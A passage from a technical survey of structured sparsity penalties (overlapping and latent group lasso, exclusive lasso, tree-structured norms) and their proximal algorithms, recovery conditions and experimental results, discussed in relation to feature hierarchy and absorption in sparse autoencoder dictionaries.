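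This ambiguity is routine when groups form a cycle, although Obozinski and colleagues describe it as relatively pathological. Take four atoms, each with weight 1, and the groups {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 4} and {3, 4}. One optimal split uses {1, 2} and {3, 4}, with pieces of length √2 each. Another uses {1, 3} and {2, 4} and has the same total length of 2.83, as does any mixture of the two. Obozinski and colleagues prove that with these groups the best split is never unique when all four atoms are active, which leads them to suggest that unique splits are the exception for general groups. However, if a group has a non-zero piece in two optimal splits, the pieces point in the same direction and differ only in length.

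Even a unique split may not use the fewest groups. With three atoms of weight 1 and the groups {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, any two groups cover all the atoms, but the best split uses all three groups. Its penalty is 2.12, compared with 2.24 for the best split over two.

This has led to two definitions of the active groups. The strong group-support contains every group that has a non-zero piece in at least one optimal split. The weak group-support also includes borderline groups, which have no non-zero piece but would gain one if their weight were slightly lower. Recovering the groups is harder than recovering the support, and the theorems treat the two separately.

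### Conditions for recovering the right groups

Suppose y = Xw* + noise, where only some entries of w* are non-zero. A sparse estimate can wrongly select an inactive column of X, one whose entry in w* is zero, if that column resembles the active ones. The penalty shrinks the active coefficients and so leaves part of the signal unexplained. An inactive column that correlates strongly enough with this remainder gets a non-zero coefficient.

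For the lasso, the irrepresentability condition makes this precise. For each inactive column, we regress it on the active columns, multiply each regression coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true coefficient, and add the results. The condition holds if the absolute value of every such sum is less than 1. Absorption violates it. If a dictionary contains a, b and (a + b)/√2, and the true code of a labrador uses the first two atoms with weight 1, then the third atom's regression coefficients are both 0.71. They sum to 1.41, so the lasso replaces the true pair with the third atom.

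*Consistency of the Group Lasso and Multiple Kernel Learning* (Bach, 2007) extended the condition to blocks. It replaces the sign of a coefficient with the direction of the block, w_j/‖w_j‖, multiplied by the block's weight d_j. Regressing an inactive block on the active ones then gives a vector whose length must be less than the inactive block's weight. If this holds for every inactive block, and λ shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/√N as the number N of observations grows, the group lasso finds the correct blocks with probability approaching 1, and its coefficients converge to the true ones. If the length exceeds the weight for some inactive block, no choice of λ achieves both.

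The case of equality is open for blocks but not for single coefficients. With enough data, the sign of a single coefficient stops changing, but the estimated direction of a block keeps changing slightly, and these changes can affect the result either way.

The condition can fail with only two blocks of two variables. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent variables with variance 1 that form the active block, with true coefficients (1, 1). In the inactive block, let X₃ and X₄ each equal 0.6X₁ + 0.6X₂ plus independent noise of variance 0.28, and let both blocks have weight 1. The direction of the active block is (0.71, 0.71), so each inactive variable contributes 0.6 × 1.41 = 0.85. The vector (0.85, 0.85) has length 1.2, which exceeds 1. The inactive block enters because, for the same coefficient length and so the same penalty, it produces 1.2 times as much of the signal X₁ + X₂ as the active block,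 with a little added noise.

The outcome depends on the true coefficients as well as the design. With coefficients (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), the length is 0.85, and with (1, −1) it is 0, so the condition holds in both cases. Knowing the groups can also help. If only X₃ is correlated with the active block and X₄ is independent of everything, the length for coefficients (1, 1) falls to 0.85 and the group lasso succeeds, but the lasso still fails because its sum for X₃ is 1.2.

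Bach found the result "rather disappointing" for practical use, since thresholding the least-squares estimate recovers the blocks without that condition, as long as the covariance matrix of the variables is invertible. He also proposed an adaptive group lasso, which uses a preliminary estimate to raise the weights of blocks that appear inactive and is consistent even where the ordinary group lasso is not.

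The plain overlapping penalty cannot recover every support. Jenatton and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, it recovers the hull, the smallest allowed support that contains the true one, with few variables or with many. With the groups {labrador, dog} and {dog, poodle}, the hull of {labrador, dog} is all three atoms, because turning off the poodle atom also turns off the dog atom. The optimality conditions resemble those for disjoint blocks, except that every group containing an active atom shrinks it, and it must be possible to split the residual's correlations with the inactive atoms among the inactive groups so that the norm of each group's share is at most the group's weight.

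For the latent penalty, Obozinski and colleagues give a necessary condition, C1, and a sufficient condition, C2, for the estimate to contain no false groups. Both use a vector α that, on each active group, points in the direction of that group's piece of the true vector and has the group's weight as its length. The columns of each inactive group are regressed on the active columns, and the regression coefficients are applied to α. C1 requires the length of the result to be at most the inactive group's weight, and C2 requires it to be strictly less. Recovering exactly the right groups also requires that the weak and strong group-supports of the true vector coincide and that its support be the whole union of its active groups.

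Unlike the conditions for disjoint blocks, C2 is hard to satisfy even when all the columns are uncorrelated, because an inactive group can share atoms with an active one. Suppose a labrador input has dog weight 1 and labrador weight 0.3, so {labrador, dog} is the only active group. If the three atoms are perpendicular, the length for {dog, poodle} is 1/√(1 + 0.3²) = 0.96, just under the limit. If the poodle atom has a cosine of more than 0.3 with the dog atom, C1 fails and the poodle group can enter the codes of labradors. A poodle atom that has absorbed part of the dog direction has a cosine above 0.3, already reaching 0.45 at t = −0.5.

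*Theoretical Properties of the Overlapping Groups Lasso* (2011) shows that the overlapping group lasso performs worse as the groups become more numerous and more complex, both in finite samples and in the limit of unlimited data. Like Bach's work on disjoint blocks, it proposes adaptive weights that are guaranteed to select correctly in that limit.

Overlap also slows computation, because the effective size of the problem is the sum of all group sizes. Qi and Li (2022), in *The Non-Overlapping Statistical Approximation to Overlapping Group Lasso*, replace the plain overlapping penalty with one that has disjoint blocks. Each block contains the variables that belong to exactly the same groups, and its weight is the sum of those groups' weights. The new penalty is never smaller than the original, and Qi and Li prove that no other penalty in a broad family with disjoint blocks lies between the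 two. They also report that, in linear regression, the new penalty matches the original in estimation error and support recovery.

For the dog example, the approximation puts each atom in its own block and gives the penalty |w₁| + 2|w₂| + |w₃|, a lasso with double weight on the dog atom. This penalty permits every support, so nothing about the groups remains except the parent's larger weight. On labrador inputs it selects t = −1, as the plain penalty does. An approximation can therefore be statistically accurate in regression and still lose the structure that a hierarchy needs.

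### What changes when the dictionary is unknown

These theorems assume that the design and the groups are known, but in dictionary learning neither is. The consistency results of Bach and of Obozinski and colleagues also require an invertible covariance matrix, which is impossible when the design has more columns than rows, as an SAE's dictionary does. More data does not help estimate a single code, because each input has its own code, whereas in regression all observations share one w*.

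In regression, the data determine the correlations between columns, but in dictionary learning these correlations result from training, and the penalty influences them. For example, L1 training produces the atom (a + b)/√2 that breaks the lasso condition above. A dictionary that satisfies the recovery condition for its own codes is therefore self-consistent, but its atoms may not be the true features.

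Group penalties can still make the code unique when the dictionary is fixed. Jenatton and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has a unique solution if one group contains all the variables, even when the covariance matrix is not invertible. It is also enough for every pair of variables to share a group. Adding a group of all atoms to the L1 penalty would thus give every activation vector a unique code. However, this selects among otherwise tied codes by convention and does not determine which dictionary is correct.

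### A structured penalty in language-model autoencoders

In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested a structured penalty, though not a group penalty, in SAEs for language models. They argue that concepts in text depend on one another and that sparsity alone may not disentangle them. Their "structured SAE" has two encoders, whose outputs S and R add up to the code. The penalty on S encourages sparsity. The penalty on R, the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), encourages low rank, so that the activations in R vary together along a few shared patterns.

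Like the group lasso, the nuclear norm adds up sizes and sets some of them to zero, but it removes directions of joint variation instead of blocks specified in advance. It therefore needs no known groups, but it also doesn't identify parents or children. It can represent that latents depend on one another, but not that one implies another.

Liu and colleagues trained the structured SAE and three alternatives on the final hidden layer of three Pythia models, with 32,768 latents and three runs per setting. The strongest alternative was p-annealing, which uses the same sparsity penalty as S but has no low-rank part. For each of 27 concepts, such as male versus female or a verb versus its past tense, they trained a linear classifier on word pairs and matched the concept to a latent. The score is the average correlation between the latents and the classifiers' outputs. The table gives these scores;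 those for Pythia 70M are averages of the published results for individual concepts.

| SAE type | Pythia 70M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.585 | 0.697 | 0.707 |
| Batch top-k | 0.568 | 0.686 | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.656 | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| Structured | 0.705 | 0.752 | 0.771 |

The low-rank part raised the score by about 0.05 on the smallest model. On the larger models the gain was about 0.01, which could be chance because the reported spread between runs was 0.010 to 0.022. The score stayed between 0.685 and 0.704 when the strength of the low-rank penalty changed by a factor of 1,000. Even the gain on the smallest model may not come from the structure itself, because the second encoder adds parameters and the penalty on R does not force it to be sparse.

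The test also provides little evidence about hierarchy. The 27 concepts are mostly grammatical changes and translations rather than parent concepts with their children, and a high correlation with a classifier does not show whether a parent latent stays on when its child is active.

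## Penalties that make siblings compete

Siblings in a hierarchy often exclude each other. A word is in French or in German, and a dog is a labrador or a poodle. The group lasso works against this pattern, because a second atom costs less when another atom in its block is already on. Zhou, Jin and Hoi introduced a penalty with the opposite effect in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection* (2010), where they used it to select features for several related prediction tasks. The exclusive lasso divides the coefficients w into groups that do not overlap and adds λ times

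½(‖w₁‖₁² + ‖w₂‖₁² + …),

where ‖w_g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in group g.

Suppose that French and German form one group and "legal text" and "recipe" form another. A code with weight 1 on both French and German has a penalty of ½ × 2² = 2. A code with weight 1 on both French and "legal text" has a penalty of ½ + ½ = 1. The L1 penalty is 2 for both codes. The group lasso penalty, with block weights of 1, is 1.41 for the first code and 2 for the second.

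The difference comes from the squaring. If the weights in a group add up to s, raising any of them increases the penalty at a rate of λs. If French is at 1, raising German from 0 increases the penalty at a rate of λ, while activating the first atom in an empty group adds almost nothing at first. The penalty depends only on each group's total, not on the number of active atoms, so weights of (1, 1) and (2, 0) get the same penalty. If every group has one member, this is the ridge regression penalty, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero.

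### The proximal step

Algorithms for penalised regression repeat a proximal step, which takes a vector z and finds the w that minimises ½‖z − w‖² plus the penalty. For the exclusive lasso, this step shrinks each entry in a group toward zero by λs, stopping at zero. The threshold λs depends on the solution, because s is the sum of the group's absolute values after shrinking.

Campbell and Allen (2017), in *Within group variable selection through the Exclusive Lasso*, update one entry at a time. Let r be the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the group. The update subtracts λr from the absolute value of z_i, replaces a negative result with zero, and divides by 1 + λ. They prove that repeating these updates converges to the exact solution.

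For example, let λ = 1 and let the two groups of z be (3, 1) and (0.5, 0.2). Starting from zero, the first entry of the first group becomes 3/2 = 1.5, and the second becomes zero because 1 is less than 1.5. In the other group, the first entry becomes 0.25, and the second becomes zero because 0.2 is less than 0.25. The result is (1.5, 0) and (0.25, 0), while the lasso with the same λ gives (2, 0) and (0, 0). The exclusive lasso removes the entry of 1 because it competes with 3, but keeps the entry of 0.5 because it competes only with 0.2.

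The closer the entries in a group are in size, the larger λ must be to leave only one nonzero. The group (3, 1) needs λ of at least 0.5, and (1, 0.9) needs at least 9. Campbell and Allen point out that the penalty never separates equal entries. For z = (1, 1), both shrink to 1/(1 + 2λ), whatever λ is.

The penalty also tends to keep at least one variable in every group. When every coefficient in a group is zero, the group's threshold λs is also zero, so a variable enters if it has any correlation with the unexplained part of the data. With noisy data, that correlation is almost never exactly zero. Increasing λ shrinks the last remaining variable in a group but does not remove it.

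### What Campbell and Allen proved and measured

Campbell and Allen proved that, in regression with known groups, the prediction error goes to zero as the number of observations grows. This result requires only a linear model with Gaussian noise, bounded data, and a bound on the penalty of the true coefficients. They also proved that the coefficients themselves converge, but that result also requires an invertible covariance matrix, as the group lasso results do.

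The second result gives conditions for selecting the right variables. It assumes that exactly one variable in each group has a non-zero coefficient, that the columns have a common scale, that the true columns are not close to linearly dependent, and that the true coefficients are large enough in total. Like the lasso's irrepresentability condition, it also assumes a limit on how well the true columns can predict a false one. The limit is 1 for the lasso and kC²λ/(C² + λ) for the exclusive lasso, where k is the number of groups and C² bounds the eigenvalues of the true columns' product matrix. With five groups and C² = λ = 1 the limit is 2.5, so the exclusive lasso can tolerate stronger correlations. If some λ also leaves exactly one variable per group, the selected variables are the true ones with probability at least 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of observations. Campbell and Allen left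 open when such a λ exists, and the tied example shows that it sometimes does not.

In their 2015 preprint of the same title, they compared the methods on simulated data with 100 observations of 100 variables in five equal groups. The correlation between variables i and j was 0.9 or 0.6 to the power |i − j|, set separately for pairs within a group and pairs in different groups. They left out weak correlations because every method selected perfectly in those cases.

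In the first simulation, each group had one true variable. With λ large enough to leave one variable per group, the exclusive lasso found 2.18 of the five true variables under the strongest correlations, and the lasso found 2.16. The gap was also small in the other two settings. A two-step version of the exclusive lasso chose a smaller λ using a standard criterion that balances fit against complexity, then kept only the largest coefficient in each group. It found 3.76 true variables in the hardest setting, while a similar cut applied to the lasso found 1.76.

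In the second simulation, three groups had one true variable each and two groups had two each. The group-wise lasso in the table fits a separate lasso to each group. Each cell gives the average number of true variables found, out of seven, followed by the number of false ones.

| Correlation within groups | Correlation between groups | Exclusive lasso | Lasso | Group-wise lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
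| 0.9 | 0.9 | 6.82 / 6.28 | 6.94 / 9.38 | 4.92 / 5.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6.74 / 6.42 | 6.94 / 9.36 | 4.78 / 6.18 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 7.00 / 3.94 | 7.00 / 5.32 | 6.72 / 2.08 |

The exclusive lasso selected about a third fewer false variables than the lasso and missed slightly more true ones. It also had the lowest prediction error in all three settings, but it beat the lasso by only about 0.03 on errors of about 1.25. Under strong correlations, nearly half of the variables it selected were still false.

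These designs suit the penalty, since every group contains a true variable. Campbell and Allen's application to the spectra of chemical mixtures also suits it, because the dictionary holds 33 molecules at 11 possible positions each and the task is to pick one position per molecule. In their simulated spectrum, the exclusive lasso roughly halved the lasso's error in the estimated concentrations, although the lasso predicted the signal itself more accurately. In *Time-to-event prediction for grouped variables using Exclusive Lasso*, Ravi and Groll (2025) use the penalty specifically to keep a member of every group. They predict patients' survival from a few clinical variables and many genomic ones, and want to prevent the genomic variables from crowding out the clinical ones.

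### Siblings that should all be off

Mutually exclusive concepts need a rule that allows at most one to be active, and often none. For example, at most one dog breed should be active on an input, and none should be active on most inputs, such as a text about tax law. An exclusive penalty on the group of breeds barely penalizes activating one of them. In a non-negative code, the group stays off only if none of its atoms has a positive inner product with the part of the activation vector that the other atoms leave unexplained, which is rare in a crowded dictionary. If 16,384 atoms form groups of eight and each group keeps one, the code has 2,048 active atoms, compared with perhaps 64 in a typical SAE.

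Adding an ordinary L1 penalty with strength μ partly fixes this. The penalty is then μ per unit for the first atom of a group and μ + λs for a further atom, so an empty group can stay empty. Alternatively, the parent can gate the group, so that the breed atoms can be active only when the dog atom is. Siblings rarely fire together in Tree SAE, a gated autoencoder that a later section describes.

Gating removes the spurious breeds from texts about tax law, but requiring at least one active breed is still wrong for a text that mentions a dog without naming its breed. The requirement is right only if the siblings exhaust the parent, meaning every dog in the data belongs to one of the listed breeds. Adding an atom for "other dogs" could force this, but it changes the parent's set of children.

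In a tree, each atom has one parent, so groups of siblings never overlap. Groups can overlap when an atom has several parents. *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via ℓ1,2-norm* (Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2014) extended the penalty to overlapping groups.

### Image regions that compete for a latent

The effect of the penalty depends on how the groups are defined. *Balanced k-Means and Min-Cut Clustering* (Chang, Nie and colleagues, 2014) defines a group as the memberships of all data points in one cluster. The penalty then depends only on the sum of the squared cluster sizes, so it favors clusters of equal size. Splitting 100 points into 50 and 50 gives a sum of 5,000, while splitting them into 90 and 10 gives 8,200. The penalty does not affect whether a point belongs to one cluster or several, which the clustering method already determines.

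Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) use the penalty similarly in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They train top-k autoencoders with 114,688 latents and k = 256 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that processes images and text. The same latents must represent both text tokens and image patches, the small squares the model divides a picture into. In an ordinary SAE, a latent that responds to a park bench may also fire on scattered patches of grass.

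To discourage this, Liao and colleagues divide each image into 20 regions by clustering patches that attend strongly to each other inside the model and lie close together. Let s_gj be the length of the vector of latent j's activations over the patches in region g. With N latents and G regions, the loss is

SAE loss + 0.1 × (1/N) Σ_j (Σ_g s_gj)² + 0.01 × (1/G) Σ_g Σ_j s_gj.

The first added term, the exclusive one, has a group for each latent. The members of each group are the regions of the image, so regions compete for a latent. The second term is a group lasso, which encourages the patches of a region to share a few latents. Both terms replace the activation with 0 or 1, so they penalise a latent for firing, regardless of how strongly it fires.

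Liao and colleagues measured how well the patches that activate a latent overlap with the best-matching region (1 is a perfect match). The average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15, and by about 0.06 over the four layers they tested. The number of active latents fell from 256 to between 180 and 215, while the explained variance stayed above 0.99. They also tested each term separately. Agreement in the last column is the overlap between the sets of latents active on two patches of the same region.

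| Added terms | Overlap with a region | Agreement within a region |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

The exclusive term produced all the gain in overlap and more than halved the agreement within regions. The group term restored part of the agreement, but the full method still had lower agreement than the ordinary SAE. The gain in overlap is partly circular, because the regions used for scoring come from the same clustering that the loss uses.

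The evidence on text is also mixed. Liao and colleagues used language models to describe what activates each latent in images and in text. Among latents with both kinds of description, the share whose descriptions agreed rose at every layer, for example from 32.2% to 34.8% at layer 15. But the share of described latents with both kinds fell from 68.1% to 40.4% at that layer. The proportion of all described latents with matching descriptions, which is the product of these two shares, therefore fell from about 22% to 14%. It also fell at layers 10 and 20 but rose slightly at layer 5.

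For a hierarchy, the exclusive term penalises the wrong latents. It heavily penalises a parent that applies to several regions, but it doesn't stop a labrador latent and a poodle latent from firing on the same patch. Suppose an image has a labrador in one region and a poodle in another of equal size, and a latent that fires throughout one region counts as 1. With separate latents for dog, labrador and poodle, the dog latent adds 2² = 4 to the penalty and the breed latents add 1 each, for a total of 6. If the breed latents absorb the dog direction and the dog latent stays off, the total is 2. Liao and colleagues found one latent for dogs in general and another for pugs, but their measures do not test for absorption.

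### Exclusivity and the absorbed dictionary

Features that never occur together can be stable in dictionary learning without a special penalty. Suppose French and German are each active on 5% of inputs, always at the same strength. While the French latent is off, the German latent's normalised value ranges from −1 to 19. This range is wide enough to satisfy Dorrell's condition for pairs at any angle between the two atoms, so nothing about this pair would cause L1 training to merge or tilt them.

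However, exclusivity can make the parent harder to find. Suppose every dog text names exactly one of two breeds, so the inputs are a + b₁ and a + b₂, where a, b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular and b₁ and b₂ have equal length. The parent never occurs alone, so the data do not determine a. The parent could equally be the average of the two inputs, a + ½(b₁ + b₂), with ½(b₁ − b₂) and its negative as the children's own directions. Both are perpendicular to this new parent, so conditional orthogonality does not rule it out.

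When the parent occurs alone, as in the running example, an exclusive penalty can select several values of the shift t. The table gives the penalty's value on a labrador input for three ways of treating the dog atom, with λ = 1 and the dog atom held at a.

| Treatment of the dog atom | t = 0 | t = −0.5 | t = −1 | Best t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group as labrador | 2 | 1.31 | 1 | −1 |
| Its own group | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.5 |
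| No penalty | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 0 |

The last row recovers the original pair because b is the shortest vector that can complete a labrador input when the dog atom is unpenalised. Exclusivity is not the reason, since an L1 penalty on the labrador atom alone would also select t = 0. However, nothing keeps an unpenalised parent off on inputs without dogs.

The first row shows the effect of making parent and child compete. At t = −1 the two latents represent "dog but not labrador" and "labrador", so exactly one of them is active on every dog input. This absorbed dictionary satisfies an exclusivity requirement perfectly, while the original pair violates it on every labrador. A method that learned groups by finding latents that never fire together would also group these two as if they were siblings.

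## Tree-structured norms and how they are computed

The exclusive lasso acts on siblings. To act on the link between parent and child, Zhao, Rocha and Yu introduced the tree-structured norm. They had regression in mind, where statisticians usually want an interaction between two variables in a model only if the variables themselves are there. As Zhao, Rocha and Yu (2009), in *The composite absolute penalties family for grouped and hierarchical variable selection*, define it, the norm has one group for each node of a tree, and the group contains the node's atom and all its descendants. For a code z, the penalty is λ times

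Ω(z) = d₁‖z₁‖ + d₂‖z₂‖ + …,

where z_g is the part of the code in group g and d_g is a positive weight. The inner norm ‖·‖ is usually the ℓ2 norm, which is the length of the vector, or the ℓ∞ norm, which is its largest absolute value.

If dog has the children labrador and poodle, the groups are {dog, labrador, poodle}, {labrador} and {poodle}. If all group weights are 1, a code with coefficients 2 on dog and 1 on labrador has a penalty of √5 + 1 ≈ 3.24 with the ℓ2 norm and 2 + 1 = 3 with the ℓ∞ norm.

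Like other plain overlapping penalties, Ω sets whole groups to zero. Zeroing the dog group also removes the labrador and poodle atoms, since the group contains both, while zeroing the labrador group removes only the labrador atom. The typical supports are therefore the empty set and every subtree that includes the root: {dog}, {dog, labrador}, {dog, poodle} and all three atoms.

A node may also hold several atoms or none. For example, the sparse group lasso, which adds an L1 penalty to the group lasso, corresponds to a two-level tree whose upper nodes hold no atoms.

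The norm penalizes an atom once for each group that contains it, so it penalizes deep atoms many times. A leaf on the fifth level of a tree, for example, is in five groups. Zhao and colleagues included the weights d_g to correct for this but set them all to 1 in their experiments. Jenatton and colleagues allow an atom to have a different weight in each group that contains it.

### Why the hierarchy constraint almost always holds

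Consider one parent and one child with penalty √(z_p² + z_c²) + |z_c|. If the child is at 1, raising the parent from 0 to 0.01 increases the penalty by only 0.00005, compared with 0.01 under L1. Whenever the child is active, the penalty has zero slope in z_p at z_p = 0, so the parent stays at exactly zero only if the reconstruction error also has zero slope there. With continuous data, this has probability zero. By contrast, if the parent is at 1, raising the child from 0 to 0.01 increases the penalty by about 0.01 because of the |z_c| term.

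Zhao and colleagues proved this for sets of variables. The child must be in every group that contains the parent, at least one group must contain the child without the parent, and the inner norm must not be L1. With L1 inside the groups, the penalty becomes |z_p| + 2|z_c|, and the parent has to pay from the start. They illustrated the effect with four variables and their pairwise interactions, some of which had large effects. The lasso let interactions in before the variables they came from. An inner norm with exponent 1.1, barely different from L1, was enough to restore the order. (An interaction has two parents, so this hierarchy is not a tree; a later section covers such cases.)

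The norm thus makes the constraint hold generically, though violations remain possible. The general theorem Jenatton and colleagues proved for overlapping groups has the same exception, because a zero can also arise by chance.

### One pass from the leaves to the root

Computing a code with this norm alternates small moves that lower the reconstruction error with a proximal step, as for the exclusive lasso. Here the proximal operator turns a vector u into the v that minimises ½‖u − v‖² + λΩ(v). For general overlapping groups it has no closed form. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, proved that for a tree a single pass gives the exact answer. With the ℓ2 norm, it works as follows:

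1. Set v = u and begin at the leaves.
2. At each node, take the part of v in that node's group and multiply it by 1 − λd_g/‖v_g‖, or by 0 if this number is negative.
3. Go on to a node only after finishing all of its children, and stop after the root.

Suppose the parent's entry is 2, the child's is 1, and λd_g is 0.5 for both groups. Shrinking the child's group first reduces the child's entry from 1 to 0.5. The parent's group now contains (2, 0.5), which has length 2.06. Shrinking this group multiplies both entries by 1 − 0.5/2.06 = 0.757, which gives (1.51, 0.38).

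The opposite order gives a wrong answer. If the root goes first, the vector becomes (1.55, 0.78), and the child's group then reduces it to (1.55, 0.28). The objective there is 1.289, which is higher than the 1.281 at (1.51, 0.38).

The order matters because a later step can change the direction of v within a group that has already been processed. At the exact solution, each active group subtracts from u a piece of length λd_g that points in the same direction as the group's part of v. When the child's group goes first, its piece meets this condition. The root's step then multiplies everything below it by one common factor, which leaves the direction unchanged, so the condition still holds. When the root goes first, it subtracts (0.45, 0.22), where the child's share is half the parent's. The child's step then lowers the ratio of child to parent in v to 0.18, so the root's piece no longer points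 along v. Jenatton and colleagues extend the argument from two nested groups to a whole tree by induction.

With the ℓ∞ norm, a step lowers the largest absolute values in the group to a common cap, chosen so that the reductions add up to λd_g. If the group's absolute values add up to less than λd_g, the whole group becomes zero. In the example, the child again falls to 0.5, and the root's step then lowers only the parent, giving (1.5, 0.5). The leaf-to-root order works here because entries that tie for the largest in a small group still tie after a later step caps them again. For inner exponents other than 1, 2 and ∞, Jenatton and colleagues construct cases in which a single pass is not exact.

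The pass visits each atom once for itself and once for each ancestor. With m atoms and a tree of depth d, this takes on the order of md operations. The ℓ2 version needs only on the order of m, because each step is a multiplication that the algorithm can delay. It first moves up the tree, recording each node's factor and the squared length that remains. In the example, the child has factor 0.5 and leaves 0.25, so the parent's group has squared length 4.25 and factor 0.757. It then moves down, multiplying each entry by its own factor and those of its ancestors, which gives 2 × 0.757 for the parent and 1 × 0.5 × 0.757 for the child. The difference between the two versions is small for the trees that Jenatton and colleagues used, which had at most five levels. For an image with 262,144 coefficients, the operator took 0.013 seconds with the ℓ2 norm and 0.02 seconds with the ℓ∞ norm. Unstructured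 shrinkage was seven to eight times faster.

### When a child is on without its parent

The algorithm also makes exceptions to the hierarchy constraint easy to find. If the parent's entry is 0.1 and the child's is 1.5, the child's step shrinks its entry to 1, and the root's step then halves both, leaving (0.05, 0.5). The parent stays nonzero because the root's step multiplies both entries by the same factor. But if the parent's entry is exactly 0, the result is (0, 0.5), so the child is active without its parent.

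Exact zeros occur only by chance in codes that can have either sign, but they are common in non-negative ones. Jenatton and colleagues show that requiring v to be non-negative means replacing the negative entries of u with zero before the pass, and they warn that the supports may then break the tree rule. For example, an input with 1.5 for the child and −0.2, or any other negative value, for the parent also gives (0, 0.5). Sparse autoencoders have non-negative codes, so this norm alone would not guarantee the tree rule in them. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead enforces the rule through the structure of the autoencoder, which a later section describes.

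### Counting groups instead of measuring them

Behind the norm is a simpler penalty that counts the groups with at least one active atom. If the support respects the tree, this count equals the L0. If it does not, the count also includes the missing ancestors. Jenatton and colleagues cite a proof by Bach that the tree norm with the ℓ∞ inner norm is the convex envelope of this count, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds it. (This holds for codes whose weights are between −1 and 1.)

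Donoho had solved the proximal step for the count itself in 1997, also by working from the leaves to the root. His method drops a subtree if keeping it reduces half the squared error by less than the subtree's total penalty, and leaves the remaining entries unshrunk. Suppose the parent's entry is 0.5, the child's is 2 and each group has a penalty of 0.5. Keeping the parent reduces the error by only 0.125, so it would be dropped on its own. Keeping the child reduces the error by 2, which exceeds the combined penalty of 1, so both stay.

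### Known trees and learned dictionaries

The clearest test of the norm uses a fixed dictionary of wavelets, which are small patterns at several scales. In an image, each coarse wavelet has four finer ones beneath it, so the wavelets form a tree. Jenatton and colleagues added noise to 12 standard images and removed it with different penalties on the wavelet coefficients. At the middle of five noise levels, with the simplest wavelets, the image quality was 26.41 decibels for the ℓ2 tree norm, 26.14 for the ℓ∞ tree norm, 25.30 for L1 and 25.27 for the group count. Each additional decibel means about 20% less squared error. Both tree norms beat L1 at every noise level with both kinds of wavelets tested.

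In dictionary learning, the atoms change too. The method first appeared in a shorter conference paper, *Proximal Methods for Sparse Hierarchical Dictionary Learning*. It minimises the average over all inputs of

½‖x − Dz‖² + λΩ(z),

with each atom's length at most 1. The procedure alternates between two problems. With D fixed, it finds the code of each input by proximal steps. With the codes fixed, it goes through the atoms about five times, moving one at a time to lower the error. Each problem is convex, but the combined problem is not, so the procedure can stop at a local optimum. Jenatton and colleagues report that in practice it was stable and did not seem to get stuck in bad ones.

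The user chooses the number of levels and the number of children per node. The tree then stays fixed, and training determines only which direction ends up at which node. For regression, the tree must come from another source. With a cancer data set of 30,017 genes, for instance, Jenatton and colleagues built it by hierarchical clustering of the gene measurements before fitting the model. They argue that dictionary learning avoids this problem because the atoms can adapt to whatever tree the penalty imposes.

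That freedom is convenient, but it makes a well-organised tree of atoms weak evidence of a tree in the data. Mairal, Jenatton and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity*, trained dictionaries on patches of natural photographs using two different group structures. With tree groups, smooth patterns appeared near the root and finely detailed ones near the leaves, and children often looked like sharper versions of their parents. With groups made of neighbouring cells on a square grid, the atoms formed a smooth map across the grid. The preprocessing differed between the two experiments, but in both the atoms took on the structure the groups prescribed. Mairal and colleagues observe that the atoms can adapt to an arbitrary structure.

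### Results against a flat dictionary

Jenatton and colleagues compared tree-structured and flat L1 dictionaries of the same size on patches of 8 × 8 pixels. They trained on 50,000 complete patches, then deleted most pixels from new patches and reconstructed the patches from the remaining pixels. The tree dictionaries used the ℓ∞ norm with all weights equal to 1. They tried 21 balanced trees with up to 401 atoms and used a separate validation set to choose the tree and the penalty strengths. Errors are percentages of a patch's squared length, so an all-zero reconstruction would have an error of 100%.

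| Missing pixels | Flat L1 dictionary | Tree dictionary | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 19.3 | 18.6 | 4% |
| 60% | 26.8 | 25.7 | 4% |
| 70% | 36.7 | 35.0 | 5% |
| 80% | 50.6 | 48.0 | 5% |
| 90% | 72.1 | 65.9 | 9% |

The differences are well above the spread between the four runs, which was at most 0.3. They are largest when 90% of the pixels are missing, which leaves only about six of the 64. At that level, the tree dictionary also did better at every size tested, from 16 to 401 atoms. A prior that restricts the supports helps most when many codes are plausible given the input alone. Activation vectors are complete, so the gains with 50% of the pixels missing are probably the better guide to what the norm would add for them. None of the figures show whether the atoms match true features, since nobody knows the true features of photographs.

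Accuracy did not improve on text. Here, each document is a list of word frequencies, each atom is a topic (a set of non-negative word weights that add up to 1), and the codes are non-negative. In a tree of 13 topics learned from 1,714 papers from the NIPS machine-learning conference, common function words collected at the root, and subjects such as neuroscience and learning theory appeared below it. Every document can use the root topic for the smallest penalty, so the words that all documents share end up there.

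Jenatton and colleagues tested how useful the codes were by training a classifier on them alone to distinguish postings in an atheism newsgroup from postings in a religion newsgroup. Flat and tree-structured dictionaries performed about equally well, and both beat standard topic models and principal component analysis. A classifier that used all 13,312 words directly did better still, with 90.9% accuracy. The argument for using a tree on text is therefore that it makes the dictionary more readable, which the study illustrates but does not measure.

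### The shift that the norm selects

None of these papers asks which of several equivalent dictionaries the norm prefers. Applying its definition to the running example gives an answer. Put the labrador atom below the dog atom, give the dog group weight 1 and the labrador's own group weight w, and hold the dog atom at a. Only the cost on labrador inputs depends on t. The weights there are again 1 + t on dog and √(1 + t²) on labrador, so the ℓ2 tree norm is

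√((1 + t)² + 1 + t²) + w√(1 + t²).

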